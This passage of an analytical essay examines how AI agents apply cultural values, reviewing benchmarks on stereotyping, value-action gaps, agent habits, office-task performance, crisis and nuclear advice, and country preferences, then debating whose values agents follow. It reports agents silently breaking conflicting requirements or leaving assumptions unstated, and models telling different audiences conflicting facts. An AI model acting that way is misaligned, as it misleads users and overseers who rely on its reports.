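A programmer in Shanghai may need a service that works well there, so the separate advice is useful. But every request in the test came from an American internet address. Language is an imperfect clue to location, so a Chinese speaker in California who received only the Chinese recommendations would get advice for the wrong country. When a choice depends on where someone is, an agent can ask for their location, or give both answers and explain the difference.

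Models can also err by stereotyping, which treats a person as the average of a group or as a caricature of it. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Gemini answered a question about the ideal job from a Dutch perspective by proposing bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama, answering as a Russian, began several times with "Comrade". An assumption that a Kenyan applicant will defer to managers would be harder to notice than these caricatures, and could keep the applicant from getting a job that calls for initiative.

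Models can instead learn from what a person says. In *CCBENCH*, Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this when giving health advice. They created 60 fictional users from six cultural backgrounds, each of whom followed some traditional norms and avoided others. For instance, one user might leave decisions to older relatives, while another from the same background would not. Earlier conversations revealed these preferences without naming the user's background. Each user then asked 52 questions taken from real health forums.

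With those conversations available, GPT-5.2 accommodated only 6.5% of the norms that users followed, but 51.7% of their wishes to avoid a norm. It accommodated 47.3% of those wishes even with no information about the user, so most of the time it was probably giving its usual advice, which happened to suit people who didn't follow the tradition, rather than resisting stereotypes. Stating the user's norms outright raised the share of followed norms it accommodated to 22.2%. The exact percentages are uncertain, since another model did the scoring and agreed with human judges only 62% to 64% of the time, but the imbalance appeared in nearly all the models and conditions.

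Telling each audience what it seems to want to hear is a separate fault, because the answer changes although the facts do not. Suppose a company's offices in Berlin and Shanghai both ask the same agent about a supplier's treatment of workers in Xinjiang. The agent may reasonably explain different legal duties to each office. But if it reports abuses to Berlin and denies them to Shanghai, at least one office has false information, and neither will notice unless they compare answers. Ozerov found that answers shifted with a company's stated location, which suggests this could happen, though the questions included matters of opinion as well as fact.

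Opinions are harder to sort, because a model that gives a more favourable view of family duty in Nairobi than in Berlin might be respecting a local outlook or flattering its users, and readers can't tell which from the answer alone. It helps if the model explains that people disagree and describes the main positions, so that someone in either city can recognise their own view and see the other. For the recruiting agent, what an applicant has written is a better guide than their nationality. For example, someone who left work for two years to nurse a parent may have explained in the covering letter what those years involved.

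## Which values show when a model acts rather than answers

A covering letter can help an applicant only if the agent opens it, gives it some weight, and hasn't already rejected the application over a missing grade. An agent makes many such decisions a day, mostly without explaining them, and the firm may see only the final shortlist.

### Where an agent makes value judgments

Missing information often forces the first judgment. The applicant with a Kenyan school-leaving grade has left the field for a German grade empty, and the agent can either convert the grade itself or ask. Suppose it has a probability $p$ of converting the grade wrongly, a mistake costs $L$, and asking costs $c$ in delay. Asking is worthwhile if

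$$pL > c$$

$L$ depends on whose losses count, so the formula is less neutral than it looks. Suppose $p$ is 20% and asking carries a loss of 1 unit. A wrongful rejection is a loss of 2 units for the firm, which has plenty of other candidates, and 50 for the applicant. If only the firm's loss counts, the expected loss from guessing is 0.4 and the agent should guess. If both losses count, it is 10.4 and the agent should ask. These numbers are invented, and a model doesn't have to do this calculation, but whenever it guesses or asks, it acts as if someone had decided whose losses matter.

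To rank people, an agent needs some idea of merit, including how to weigh the two years spent nursing a parent. Refusing a request requires an idea of what an employer may ask for. If a manager told the agent to search applicants' social media for their politics, it could do so, decline, or ask whether the firm had checked that this was legal. When to stop is also a choice, since an agent that stops reading once it has twenty strong candidates never gets to the people who applied late, perhaps because they had to borrow a computer.

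Small differences can also compound. Suppose the recruiting agent checks the basic requirements, scores the CV, and then chooses whom to interview. Applicants with a career gap pass each of these three stages 45% of the time, while equally able applicants without one pass 50% of the time. Interviews then go to 9.1% of the first group (0.45³) and 12.5% of the second (0.5³), so a relative disadvantage of 10% at each stage grows to about 27% over all three. An auditor who looked at only one stage might think the gap too small to matter.

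This assumes that the stages assess applications independently. If all three used the same score and cut-off, everyone who passed the first stage would pass the others, and the gap would stay at one tenth. A later stage could also favour people whom an earlier one had marked down. Compounding is worst when each stage assesses the application afresh but with the same preference. This could easily happen if one model does all three jobs, or if the firm puts a decision model with a similar preference in front of it.

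### Stated values and chosen actions

A firm choosing a model could ask it what it values, and *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested how well the answers predict the model's choices. The study combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work, health and religion, and with 56 values from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. For each combination, a language model wrote one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, for a total of 14,784 actions. Seven models then stated how far they agreed with each value in each setting and, in a separate task, picked one of the two actions.

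The models' choices contradicted the values they had stated in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 cases, depending on the model. In one example about work in India, a model rejected the value of "social power" but chose to make the team's decisions and enforce its own deadlines. GPT-3.5-turbo acted on a value it had rejected in 1,385 of its 1,421 contradictions. Claude Sonnet 4 more often failed to act on a value it had endorsed, which accounted for 903 of its 1,106 contradictions.

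Shen and colleagues conclude that stated values and actions align poorly, but this depends a lot on their main measure, the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2d}{2d + m}$$

Here $d$ is the number of cases in which the model rejected the value both times, and $m$ is the number of contradictions. The score leaves out cases in which the model endorsed a value and then acted on it, which are the majority. If a model endorses the value both times in 75 cases out of 100, rejects it both times in 10, and contradicts itself in 15, it is consistent 85% of the time, but its F1 score is only 0.57. The models' scores for individual countries ranged from 0.30 to 0.67, excluding GPT-3.5-turbo, which did much worse.

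I find the plain rate of contradiction more informative. If statements and choices were unrelated, and a model rejected a quarter of the values in each task, the two would conflict 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). Some of the contradictions may come from badly written actions, since annotators with relevant cultural backgrounds judged only 88% of a sample to be correct. So these models' statements predicted their choices imperfectly, but much better than chance.

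Several models scored lower when the setting was in Africa or Asia. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.51 for the United States and 0.30 for Uganda. That fits the evidence that models apply the customs of some countries much less reliably than those of others. But the model that wrote the actions may also have applied Ugandan customs less reliably, and so produced clumsier actions.

The link was weaker in a second study. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question offers four actions, each expressing a different one of Schwartz's ten values, such as security, tradition or power. Five American and five Chinese models answered the questions and filled in a standard 40-item questionnaire about their values. Forty-seven people born and living in the United States did the same, but each got only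 about 107 of the multiple-choice questions.

A model's questionnaire scores for the ten values had an average correlation of only 0.32 with how often it chose actions reflecting each value, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The correlation for people was slightly higher, at 0.41.

This may not be a failure to live up to one's values. In one dilemma, a separated mother learns that her three-year-old is about to meet his father's new partner. She could insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed, focus on the boy's enjoyment, or remind her former partner of family traditions. Someone who cares deeply about tradition could still think that proposing a meeting is the best option. Still, the low correlation means that a questionnaire predicts such advice poorly.

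The models did much better with values that the researchers gave them. When told to pick the action that best expressed a particular value, four of the models were right 88.7% of the time on average. They did slightly worse when told to act as a person who held that value. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped the most, by 3.9 percentage points on average and 6.6 for its worst value. Huang and colleagues call this "role-play resistance", which overstates a small drop. The results are fairly encouraging for firms, because a clear instruction seems to predict a model's choices much better than the model's own account of its values.

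Every pair of models had a correlation between 0.99 and 1.00 in how often they chose each of the ten values, whether or not their developers were from the same country. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

Part of that contrast is an artefact. The correlation compares totals, so two models could disagree about many individual dilemmas and still match. Most of the models also answered all 15,000 questions, while each person answered only about 107, so chance alone makes people look less alike. When the researchers averaged the people's choices, the averages also correlated 0.99 with the models'. Perhaps some kinds of action, such as proposing a talk, are better advice than others, such as pulling rank, and the models have converged on good advice more than on any country's values. The study had no Chinese participants, so it can't show whether people in China would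 have agreed with that advice. But its results make it less likely that American and Chinese models differ much in everyday moral advice, at least in English.

In both studies, "acting" means picking from a few written options. An agent has to notice that there is something to decide and then come up with the options itself. Its surroundings may also change its behaviour. Ozerov found that Chinese models were less favourable to Beijing when they ran inside a coding harness.

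### Habits of conduct, by company and country

*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents behave when nobody lists the options. In the study, 18 models carried out 86 everyday tasks, three times each. The agents could search the web, run code and ask questions of a user played by another model. Each task had several reasonable approaches. For example, when a parent asks how to limit a child's tablet use, Claude asks which device it is, while GPT gives instructions for several devices without asking.

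Three researchers and three language models had earlier compared 408 such runs and reduced the differences to 23 habits, including when an agent asks questions, how it handles conflicting requirements, and whether it suggests next steps. A language model then labelled every run, and in a check it agreed with the majority of human annotators 84% of the time.

A model's profile records how often it behaves in each possible way on each habit. The similarity of two profiles is

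$$1 - \frac{1}{23}\sum_{h=1}^{23}\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_{hi} - q_{hi}|$$

where $p_{hi}$ and $q_{hi}$ are the shares of runs in which the two models show behaviour $i$ on habit $h$. If one model asks the user something in 60% of its runs and another in 30%, they differ by 0.3 on that habit, so their similarity on it is 0.7.

The average similarity across all pairs of models was 0.80. It was 0.93 within OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and 0.91 within both Alibaba's Qwen family and Google's Gemma family. Claude models were the exception at 0.77, mainly because the large Opus and the small Haiku behave differently. The habits were also stable. When Song and colleagues built a profile from half of the tasks and compared it with profiles from the other half, the closest match always came from the same family.

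The developer's country doesn't seem to shape these habits. In the general tendencies of four companies' models, the American companies do not form a group distinct from Alibaba. The smaller GPT and Claude models are sometimes exceptions to these tendencies.

| Habit | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about missing information | Mostly stated | Mostly stated | Often unstated | Often unstated |
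| Requirements that conflict | Explains and offers an alternative | Explains and offers an alternative | Often breaks or changes one without saying so | Often breaks or changes one without saying so |
| Running code | Often does without | Often, before and after the first result | Often does without (Gemma) | Often, before and after the first result |
| Searching the web | Less | More (Opus 5) | Less (Gemma) | More |

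Alibaba's models behave like Google's in the first two rows and like Anthropic's in the last two. This is fairly good evidence that models' conduct varies more by company than by country. It can't rule out a smaller effect of country, which Song and colleagues don't analyse. They tested models from five American companies and only two Chinese ones, Alibaba and DeepSeek, with a single model from DeepSeek. Seven companies make 21 possible pairs, so even if Alibaba and DeepSeek turned out to be the most alike, that would happen by chance one time in 21.

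The first row matters most for the Kenyan applicant. If the agent notes that it converted the school grade, someone at the firm can check the conversion, but if it enters a number without comment, nobody will know that the grade was converted.

The firm couldn't find this out reliably by asking the model. When 14 of the models answered multiple-choice questions about their own typical behaviour, their answers matched what they most often did on 50.9% of the habits, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. The best, GPT-5.6 Terra, got 69.6% right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 34.8%.

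Instructions changed some habits a lot and others hardly at all. Song and colleagues told two Gemma models to adopt whichever behaviour they showed least. On average, the larger model's use of that behaviour rose from 3.6% to 23.0% of runs. Its heavy use of decorative symbols rose from 16.5% to 98.4%, but its rarest way of handling missing information rose only from 1.6% to 11.6%, and in the smaller model this didn't change at all. Models followed instructions about values far better in the multiple-choice dilemmas, probably because each question made it clear that they had to choose, whereas an agent that doesn't notice it is guessing can't follow an instruction about guesses.

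The same study provides some evidence about distillation, which might have passed American attitudes to Chinese models. The researchers trained the smaller Gemma model on Claude Opus 5's runs. Its similarity to Opus was 0.604 before training and 0.601 or 0.607 afterwards, depending on the training method. This counts against the idea that ways of working pass easily from one model to another. But the researchers trained only one small model, using examples from just 86 tasks, far fewer than a company could collect. Moral opinions may also transfer more readily than ways of working.

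### Whether agents serve people equally well

An agent can also disadvantage people by doing their work badly. *WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares how well agents complete office tasks in different places. The comparison helps show whose work agents do badly, but it tests equal service rather than values, since an agent that fails may lack the skill.

The benchmark has 1,600 tasks, 200 for each of eight cultural settings, and covers seven languages, with separate settings for American and British English. The researchers wrote new tasks for each setting instead of translating one set, and had local people review them. In a French task, the agent works for Amélie, who checks expense claims at a home-care association in Lyon. It has to multiply 112 kilometres by €0.38, update a spreadsheet and email the treasurer. The answer has to read 42,56, because a French treasurer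 expects a decimal comma. An agent succeeds only if it gets the result right and leaves every unrelated file untouched.

The table covers some of the models and gives the percentage of tasks each one completed. The European column is the average for Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, French and German.

| Model | American English | Five European languages | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.4 | 48.0 | 38.6 |
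| GPT-5 | 57.4 | 47.5 | 38.8 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 56.0 | 45.8 | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.6 | 23.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 13.8 | 10.4 | 13.8 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 12.5 | 10.9 | 7.5 |

Qwen-3-4B did exactly as well in Chinese as in American English, although Ranaldi and colleagues write that Chinese trailed for every model. Qwen-3-32B scored 12.5 points lower in Chinese than in American English, while GPT-5 scored 18.6 lower and Gemini 19.8 lower. Here the developer's country does seem to matter. GPT-5 and Gemini are slightly ahead of Qwen-3-32B in English, but someone working in Chinese would do better with Qwen-3-32B. Both Chinese models come from Alibaba, however, so this too could be specific to one company.

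Much of the gap comes from agents using the wrong country's conventions, such as American date order in an Italian letter. In a hand-checked sample of 400 failures, this accounted for 6.8% of those in English, 21.4% of those in other languages and 26.9% of those in Chinese. If the first two shares held for Gemini, wrong conventions would explain roughly 8.6 of the 11.2 points it lost outside English. In these cases, the agents generally understood the request but carried it out as if the user lived somewhere else. About 14% of failures came from stopping before the task was finished.

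The tasks differ between settings, so the Chinese ones may be harder. Qwen-3-4B's results suggest this isn't the whole explanation, but the model completed too few tasks for this to be strong evidence. WorldBench also includes no African setting. If agents make mistakes with decimal commas in Lyon, there is little reason to expect them to handle Kenyan school grades well.

### Advice in international crises

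How a model weighs risks is easier to see when the stakes are extreme. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, and the company Scale AI have tested what models recommend to governments. CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* has 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The researchers put different countries in the main roles and collected 66,473 observations. When the only options were to escalate or not, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended force about 17% of the time and a small Llama 3.1 model, also American, about 45%.

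CSIS's results are poor evidence of a national difference in escalation, because American models were at both ends of the range. *Hawkish AI?* (CSIS, 2025) nevertheless presented escalation largely as a Chinese problem, warning that DeepSeek-V3 shared a "troubling tendency" with other Chinese models such as Qwen2. Its own analysis also placed DeepSeek alongside Google's Gemini and the small Llama model.

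All the models in that analysis also gave more hawkish advice to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia and China. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found roughly the reverse for nuclear weapons. They gave four American and four Chinese models 151 scenarios, varied which country was making the decision, and asked each version five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. In the crisis scenarios, the options ranged from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons.

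On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States, the lowest rate of the nine nuclear states. The two patterns are compatible, since a model may have learned both that Western powers use conventional force readily and that North Korea relies on nuclear threats. In a small check of the models' reasoning, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Some of these differences could therefore be sound strategy for the state concerned, so Jensen and colleagues don't call them bias. But a model that reproduces each state's reputation may also help to confirm it.

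Zhipu's GLM chose nuclear options most often, in 23% of answers, followed by DeepSeek. Baidu's ERNIE chose them least, in 8%. All three models are Chinese, and the researchers decline to attribute the differences to the developers' countries. Nearly all the nuclear options chosen were threats, and each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of cases.

The last figure replaces a more alarming one from *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, a CSIS commentary that two of the same researchers published before President Trump met President Xi in May 2026. The commentary reported that DeepSeek recommended nuclear use more than 10% of the time, and that DeepSeek and Qwen were significantly more likely than other models to advise states to acquire nuclear weapons. In the August paper, which tested a somewhat different set of models, almost every answer opposed acquiring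 them, and no two models differed significantly.

Single results like these are unreliable because the models are inconsistent. All five runs of a crisis question gave the same answer only 43% of the time. Of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations, 78% were on questions where it gave a non-nuclear answer in another run. So its high rate reflects inconsistency at least as much as a stable preference for threats.

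The fixed options also distort some results. GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate on arms control about 70% of the time. When the researchers repeated a few of those questions with "none of the above" as an extra choice, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time proposed cooperation with conditions. All the prompts were in English, which could also affect the results. Jensen and colleagues cite Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

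### Which countries models favour

The CSIS tests measure what a model recommends that a country do. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, has tried to measure which countries models favour. According to the method page for its *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, the test gives a model two countries at a time and asks which one's growing influence it would welcome more, or which it trusts more to be a force for good. Each pair appears in both orders because models sometimes pick an option just because it comes first.

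A formula like the one used to train reward models then turns the choices into a ranking. Countries receive Elo scores, as players do in chess, and a lead of 100 points means the model would pick the higher-scoring country about 64% of the time. *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) reports clear differences in whom the models favour and trust. The published comparison covers Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Only DeepSeek's model is Chinese, so the comparison can't separate the influence of China from that of DeepSeek.

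Dropping refusals may also exaggerate a model's preferences. Suppose a model declines to choose between Kenya and Germany nine times out of ten and picks Germany the tenth time. The ranking would record a preference for Germany, even though the model usually declined to choose.

The results published so far don't suggest that models simply favour their developer's country. The dashboard builds on *Utility Engineering*, a paper from February 2025. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, the paper's main claim is that models' preferences become more structured and predictable as the models get larger. The blogger Arctotherium, writing in Pirate Wires, points to another of the paper's results, in which the choices of GPT-4o, an American model, implied that a Nigerian life was worth about 20 American ones.

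*Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) found that DeepSeek favours Western leaders, although it rates Xi Jinping higher than other models do, especially in simplified Chinese. That fits the earlier comparisons of moral attitudes and political figures.

A forced choice between lives is very different from reading CVs, and preferences shown in one task may not carry over to another. GPT-4o's forced choices therefore don't establish that a recruiting agent built on it would favour Kenyans over Germans. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), which examines preferences among 15 countries in tasks such as writing a school essay or a video script, argues that the context of use changes what a model prefers.

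### Separating the country from the company

A more direct test would keep the job the same and change only the client's nationality. The closest example is Hirundo's experiment on the security of code that a Qwen model wrote for American and Chinese clients. A repeat would need to fix the tasks in advance and include American models, because without them researchers can't tell whether the developer's country contributes to a difference between clients.

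Purchases would make a good second test. Ong and Vikati found that coding agents recommended more Chinese suppliers when asked in Chinese, but their study varied the language of the request rather than the client's nationality. A researcher could instead send an agent identical orders in English from a German, a Kenyan and a Chinese buyer, and record the price it paid, how many suppliers it compared, and whether it asked before paying. Delivery costs and trade restrictions would justify some differences, but it would be much harder to justify comparing fewer suppliers for the Kenyan buyer.

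Few studies both vary the developer's country and observe models acting. Huang and colleagues and Jensen and colleagues tested a balanced set of American and Chinese models, but had them choose from written options. Song and colleagues observed agents doing whole tasks, but included models from only two Chinese companies. The petition experiment comes closer because it tested how models from both countries responded to requests for practical help, though only in single replies and only on politics.

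To test this with the recruiting agent, researchers could run models from at least four American and four Chinese companies in the same harness, with the same applications, changing one detail at a time, such as the career gap or the degree from Taipei. With four from each country, there are 35 ways to divide the eight companies into two groups of four. If only chance were at work, the split by country would show the largest difference one time in 35. Testing more models from the same eight companies would not lower that probability, because models from one company tend to behave alike.

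## Whose values agents should follow

An experiment can show how an agent treats the two years someone spent nursing a parent, but not how it should treat them. People can be wrong about morality, so even a complete record of what everyone does and believes would not settle the question. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) therefore separates the technical problem of giving an agent values from the normative problem of choosing them.

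He doubts that engineers can solve the technical problem first and add the values later. Many agents learn by maximising a numerical score, which suits moral theories in which the right act is the one that produces the most good. It suits rights less well, because a right rules out certain treatment of a person however much others would gain from it. If the recruiting agent maximised the average performance of new staff, it would have no reason to give any particular applicant a fair hearing unless someone added that as a separate requirement.

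### Universal human rights

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, lists in 30 articles the rights people have simply because they are human. In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) propose it as a common standard for AI. They want to prevent value imposition, in which AI systems used worldwide are shaped by the local values of the places that build them, and the people affected have little chance to object.

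The best argument for basing agents' values on human rights is that these rights protect people from their own governments and from the majorities around them. A country's laws may not protect some groups, and an agent that follows only those laws will treat these groups no better. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights offers a standard from outside the country, and it covers kinds of discrimination that debates within one country may neglect. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that research on fair algorithms relies heavily on American law, so it deals mostly with race and gender and rarely with religion or language. An employer in Nairobi could reject a job applicant because of any of the four.

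The EU's AI Act, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the Council of Europe's convention on AI already use international human rights law as their standard, according to *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

Critics call the Declaration a Western document and its spread a new kind of imperialism. Prabhakaran and colleagues answer that the drafting committee included representatives from China, Chile, the Soviet Union, Lebanon and India. Many colonies later became independent, and two treaties of 1966 drew on a much larger group of countries. The researchers concede that Western governments have sometimes used human rights for their own ends, but point out that anti-colonial movements used them too. They also treat respect for rights as necessary but not sufficient, since rights don't cover everything that matters.

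This is a good answer to the complaint about origins, but it does less to settle how an agent should apply the rights. Gabriel writes that negative rights, such as freedom from violence, have wide support but give no guidance in many situations, while positive rights, such as access to health care, give more guidance but have less support. Two people could also endorse a right to non-discrimination but disagree about whether marking someone down for a career gap violates it.

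Models also apply the rights unevenly. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts one of 24 rights. They translated the scenarios into seven more languages and had eleven models respond. Scores ran from 1, for strongly rejecting the restriction, to 5, for strongly endorsing it. The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones. Most also accepted limits more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 varied most between languages, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. System prompts that described the model as a defender of individual rights or of government authority shifted the scores substantially.

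The right to work is among the rights that the models protected less, which is bad for job applicants. A higher score isn't always a mistake, since a government may have good reason to restrict movement after an earthquake. GPT-4.1 also scored the written answers. Two people who scored a sample of 100 gave the same score only 56% of the time, but were within one point of each other 95% of the time. Small differences between languages may therefore mean little, but a gap as wide as GPT-3.5's is hard to explain by inconsistent scoring.

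### Local standards

Agents could instead follow the standards of the place where they work. People generally accept that they should not live under rules made by foreigners they can't vote out, and an agent that makes thousands of decisions in a country is a little like a rule. Gabriel finds it appealing to align AI with the principles of justice that its society endorses. Americans already do this when they judge parole algorithms by American ideas of fairness. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025) add in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* that whether an action is acceptable often depends on local practice, so a model that can't adjust to local practice will give bad advice.

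China Daily's *Dividing AI into 'virtuous' West, 'sinister' others risky algorithm* (2026), an opinion column in a Chinese state newspaper, also makes a version of this argument. It objects to treating American AI as safer because of its nationality, and praises Chinese developers for releasing models that organisations can inspect, modify and run themselves. Such models do give local organisations more control than a closed American service, but the column doesn't mention the political positions that can come with a downloaded model.

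The main difficulty is deciding what the local standard is. "Local standards" could mean the law, the majority's opinion, the customs of one region or the local manager's instructions. Plum and colleagues describe culture as contested and shaped by power, which fits the survey evidence of wide disagreement within countries. A government may not speak for its people either. If the authorities prevent people from organising a petition, the government's official positions are poor evidence of what those people would have petitioned for.

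Defenders can reply that disagreement within a country is a reason to let its own institutions settle the matter, rather than a company in California. This argument is persuasive where people are free to argue and to change the law, but much less so elsewhere.

Gabriel sees three further limits. First, if every local standard were acceptable, whoever governed a territory could use AI for any kind of oppression. Second, decent societies disagree with one another, so local standards offer no solution when people in several countries are involved, such as the recruiting agent's German employer and Kenyan applicants. Third, AI may be hard to divide into national versions, just as the internet kept much of its original design despite governments' efforts to localise it. System prompts and fine-tuning have made local versions easier to make than he may have expected in 2020, but the original developer's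 choices often remain in them.

### Why relativism does not settle who has authority

People sometimes defend local standards by appealing to moral relativism, the view that moral claims are true only relative to a society's standards. On this view, "a woman needs nobody's permission to take a job" could be true in one country and false in another. A separate, political claim is that outsiders have no authority to impose their values on a society, even if those values are correct.

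Moral relativism doesn't establish that outsiders should not impose their values. That is itself a moral claim, so if relativism is true, the claim holds only relative to societies whose standards include it. Suppose a company comes from a society that believes in spreading its values. A relativist can tell the company that other societies disagree, but not that it is wrong by its own standards. Deriving non-interference from relativism would require a duty of tolerance that binds everybody, and relativism rules out such a duty.

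The political claim doesn't need relativism either. Someone may be certain that their neighbors divided an inheritance unfairly and still have no right to redistribute it. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, similarly distinguish two reasons for accepting an AI system's decision. One is that the decision is likely to be right, which is why patients defer to a surgeon, and the other is that it came from a legitimate process, which is why voters accept the victory of a candidate they opposed. An agent could be right about career gaps and still lack the authority to enforce its view on Kenyan employers, and a legitimate process could produce a morally wrong rule.

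Gabriel reaches much the same conclusion. He argues that even if philosophers discovered the true moral theory, they could not reliably convince everyone else, and building it into powerful machines would impose it on people who reasonably disagreed. He thinks the dispute over whether moral facts exist matters less than it seems, because in practice developers can align AI only with somebody's beliefs about value.

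Surveys can't establish relativism, since people may disagree about a question that has a right answer. People who disagree may also share many values. *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism* (Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes relativism from pluralism, the view that there are many moral values rather than a single overriding one. A pluralist can hold that privacy and public safety matter everywhere but that societies may balance them differently.

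The political claim also has limits, because an agent that declines a task isn't governing anyone if the firm can do the task by hand or use another model. But if the few models that everybody depends on all decline, the refusal works more like a law, and the developers owe people a better justification for it.

### A fair procedure

This leaves the question of what could give anyone authority over an agent that works in many countries. Gabriel's answer comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that free people will always hold different but reasonable views about how to live. They may still agree on principles for one limited subject, each for their own reasons. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. A Muslim, a Confucian and an atheist could all accept that a recruiting agent must tell applicants why it rejected them, without agreeing on why people deserve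 an explanation.

One way to look for such principles is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society, a condition Rawls called the veil of ignorance. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tried this in five studies with 2,508 participants, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023). Participants behind the veil more often chose principles for AI that gave priority to the worst-off, and more often stood by their choice on reflection. Concern for fairness explained this better than politics or attitudes to risk did. In hiring, someone who doesn't know whether they will be the manager or the applicant with the career gap has reason to care about both.

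Voting is more familiar, but it can fail to give a clear answer. Suppose three equal-sized groups rank three ways to treat a career gap spent caring for a relative.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ignore it | Credit it | Ask about it |
| 2 | Credit it | Ask about it | Ignore it |
| 3 | Ask about it | Ignore it | Credit it |

Two groups out of three prefer ignoring the gap to crediting it, two prefer crediting it to asking, and two prefer asking to ignoring it. Each option loses to one of the others by two to one, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. Gabriel cites work by the economist Kenneth Arrow and others showing that any rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking violates at least one very mild condition of reasonableness. Gabriel still thinks discussion and voting can make a decision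 legitimate.

Gabriel later developed the argument with Geoff Keeling, a philosopher at Google. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) criticises two common goals for AI, that it should do what people intend and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. Both leave too much open when an agent deals with several parties, and both neglect the need to justify an agent's behaviour to the people it affects. The paper's alternative is to align agents with whatever principles a fair process produces. The Kenyan applicant would then be entitled to a justification whether or not they were a customer.

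Schuster and Kilov argue that current training methods don't supply such a process. They examine crowdworkers' moral judgments, training on raters' verdicts, and written constitutions, and argue that none gives people who reasonably disagree a good reason to accept a controversial decision.

Collecting many judgments is appealing partly because of the Condorcet jury theorem. If three people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as more people join. But if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, and adding people makes it worse. Nobody has a test for whether crowdworkers are usually right about career gaps, the way a biopsy can show whether doctors are usually right about a mole.

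A harder problem for the procedural view is that someone has to decide which disagreements count as reasonable. Schuster and Kilov include only outlooks compatible with basic liberal values, such as freedom of thought and respect for individual rights. A conservative religious community could object that this settles much of the argument in advance. Gabriel partly answers this objection by allowing, following Rawls, that societies that aren't liberal may endorse principles of justice from their own overlapping consensus. This opens the procedure to more societies but weakens the guarantee that individuals within them get a say.

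### Decolonial and relational critiques

Some critics think discussion of consensus starts too late, after a few companies and governments have already taken control. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, use the term "coloniality" for power relations that outlast colonial rule and still shape work, culture and what counts as knowledge. They suggest technology companies could be seen as metropoles, or centres of power, with consumers and civil society at the periphery.

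Mohamed and colleagues describe how the British company Cambridge Analytica tested its political tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, intending to use them later in the United States and Britain. It chose the two countries partly because their data protection laws were weaker. Mohamed and colleagues also cite a review of AI ethics guidelines that found Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America underrepresented. India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows at the 2019 G20 summit because they did not see their concerns represented in it.

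If the problem is who holds power, more representative data won't fix it. A developer could survey ten thousand Kenyans and reproduce their average opinion perfectly, but it would still have chosen the questions and could discard the results next year. Mohamed and colleagues want developers to examine their own assumptions as part of technical work, to learn from the people they usually set out to teach, and to build systems with the communities that will use them.

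Relational critics object that the debate is too individualistic, since surveys, votes and lists of rights mostly treat people as separate holders of opinions and claims. Gabriel mentions Ubuntu, a family of ideas in sub-Saharan African philosophy built around the saying that "a person is a person through other persons". On this view, respect for relationships, including those that technology affects, is part of human dignity. Confucian ethics also gives a central place to relationships and their duties, such as those between parent and child. On either view, the two years spent nursing a parent look more like evidence of what kind of colleague someone would be than a gap in a CV.

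These traditions needn't reject human rights. Gabriel cites the philosopher Joshua Cohen, who finds support for such rights in African, Islamic, Confucian and Western thought. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite him too. But an ethic based on relationships doesn't protect everyone in them equally. If women do most of the caring, praising care can lead others to expect more of it from them.

Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the world into metropole and periphery can reduce it to "the West and the rest", and that academics who speak for the oppressed may misreport what those people want. Chinese developers also fit the division poorly, because their open-weight models reduce Africa's dependence on American companies but may create a new dependence on Chinese ones. In addition, the critique doesn't specify how agents should behave now. Its defenders can fairly answer that they are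 addressing a different question, which is who should write the instructions. But agents are already screening applicants, who need some standard to apply in the meantime.

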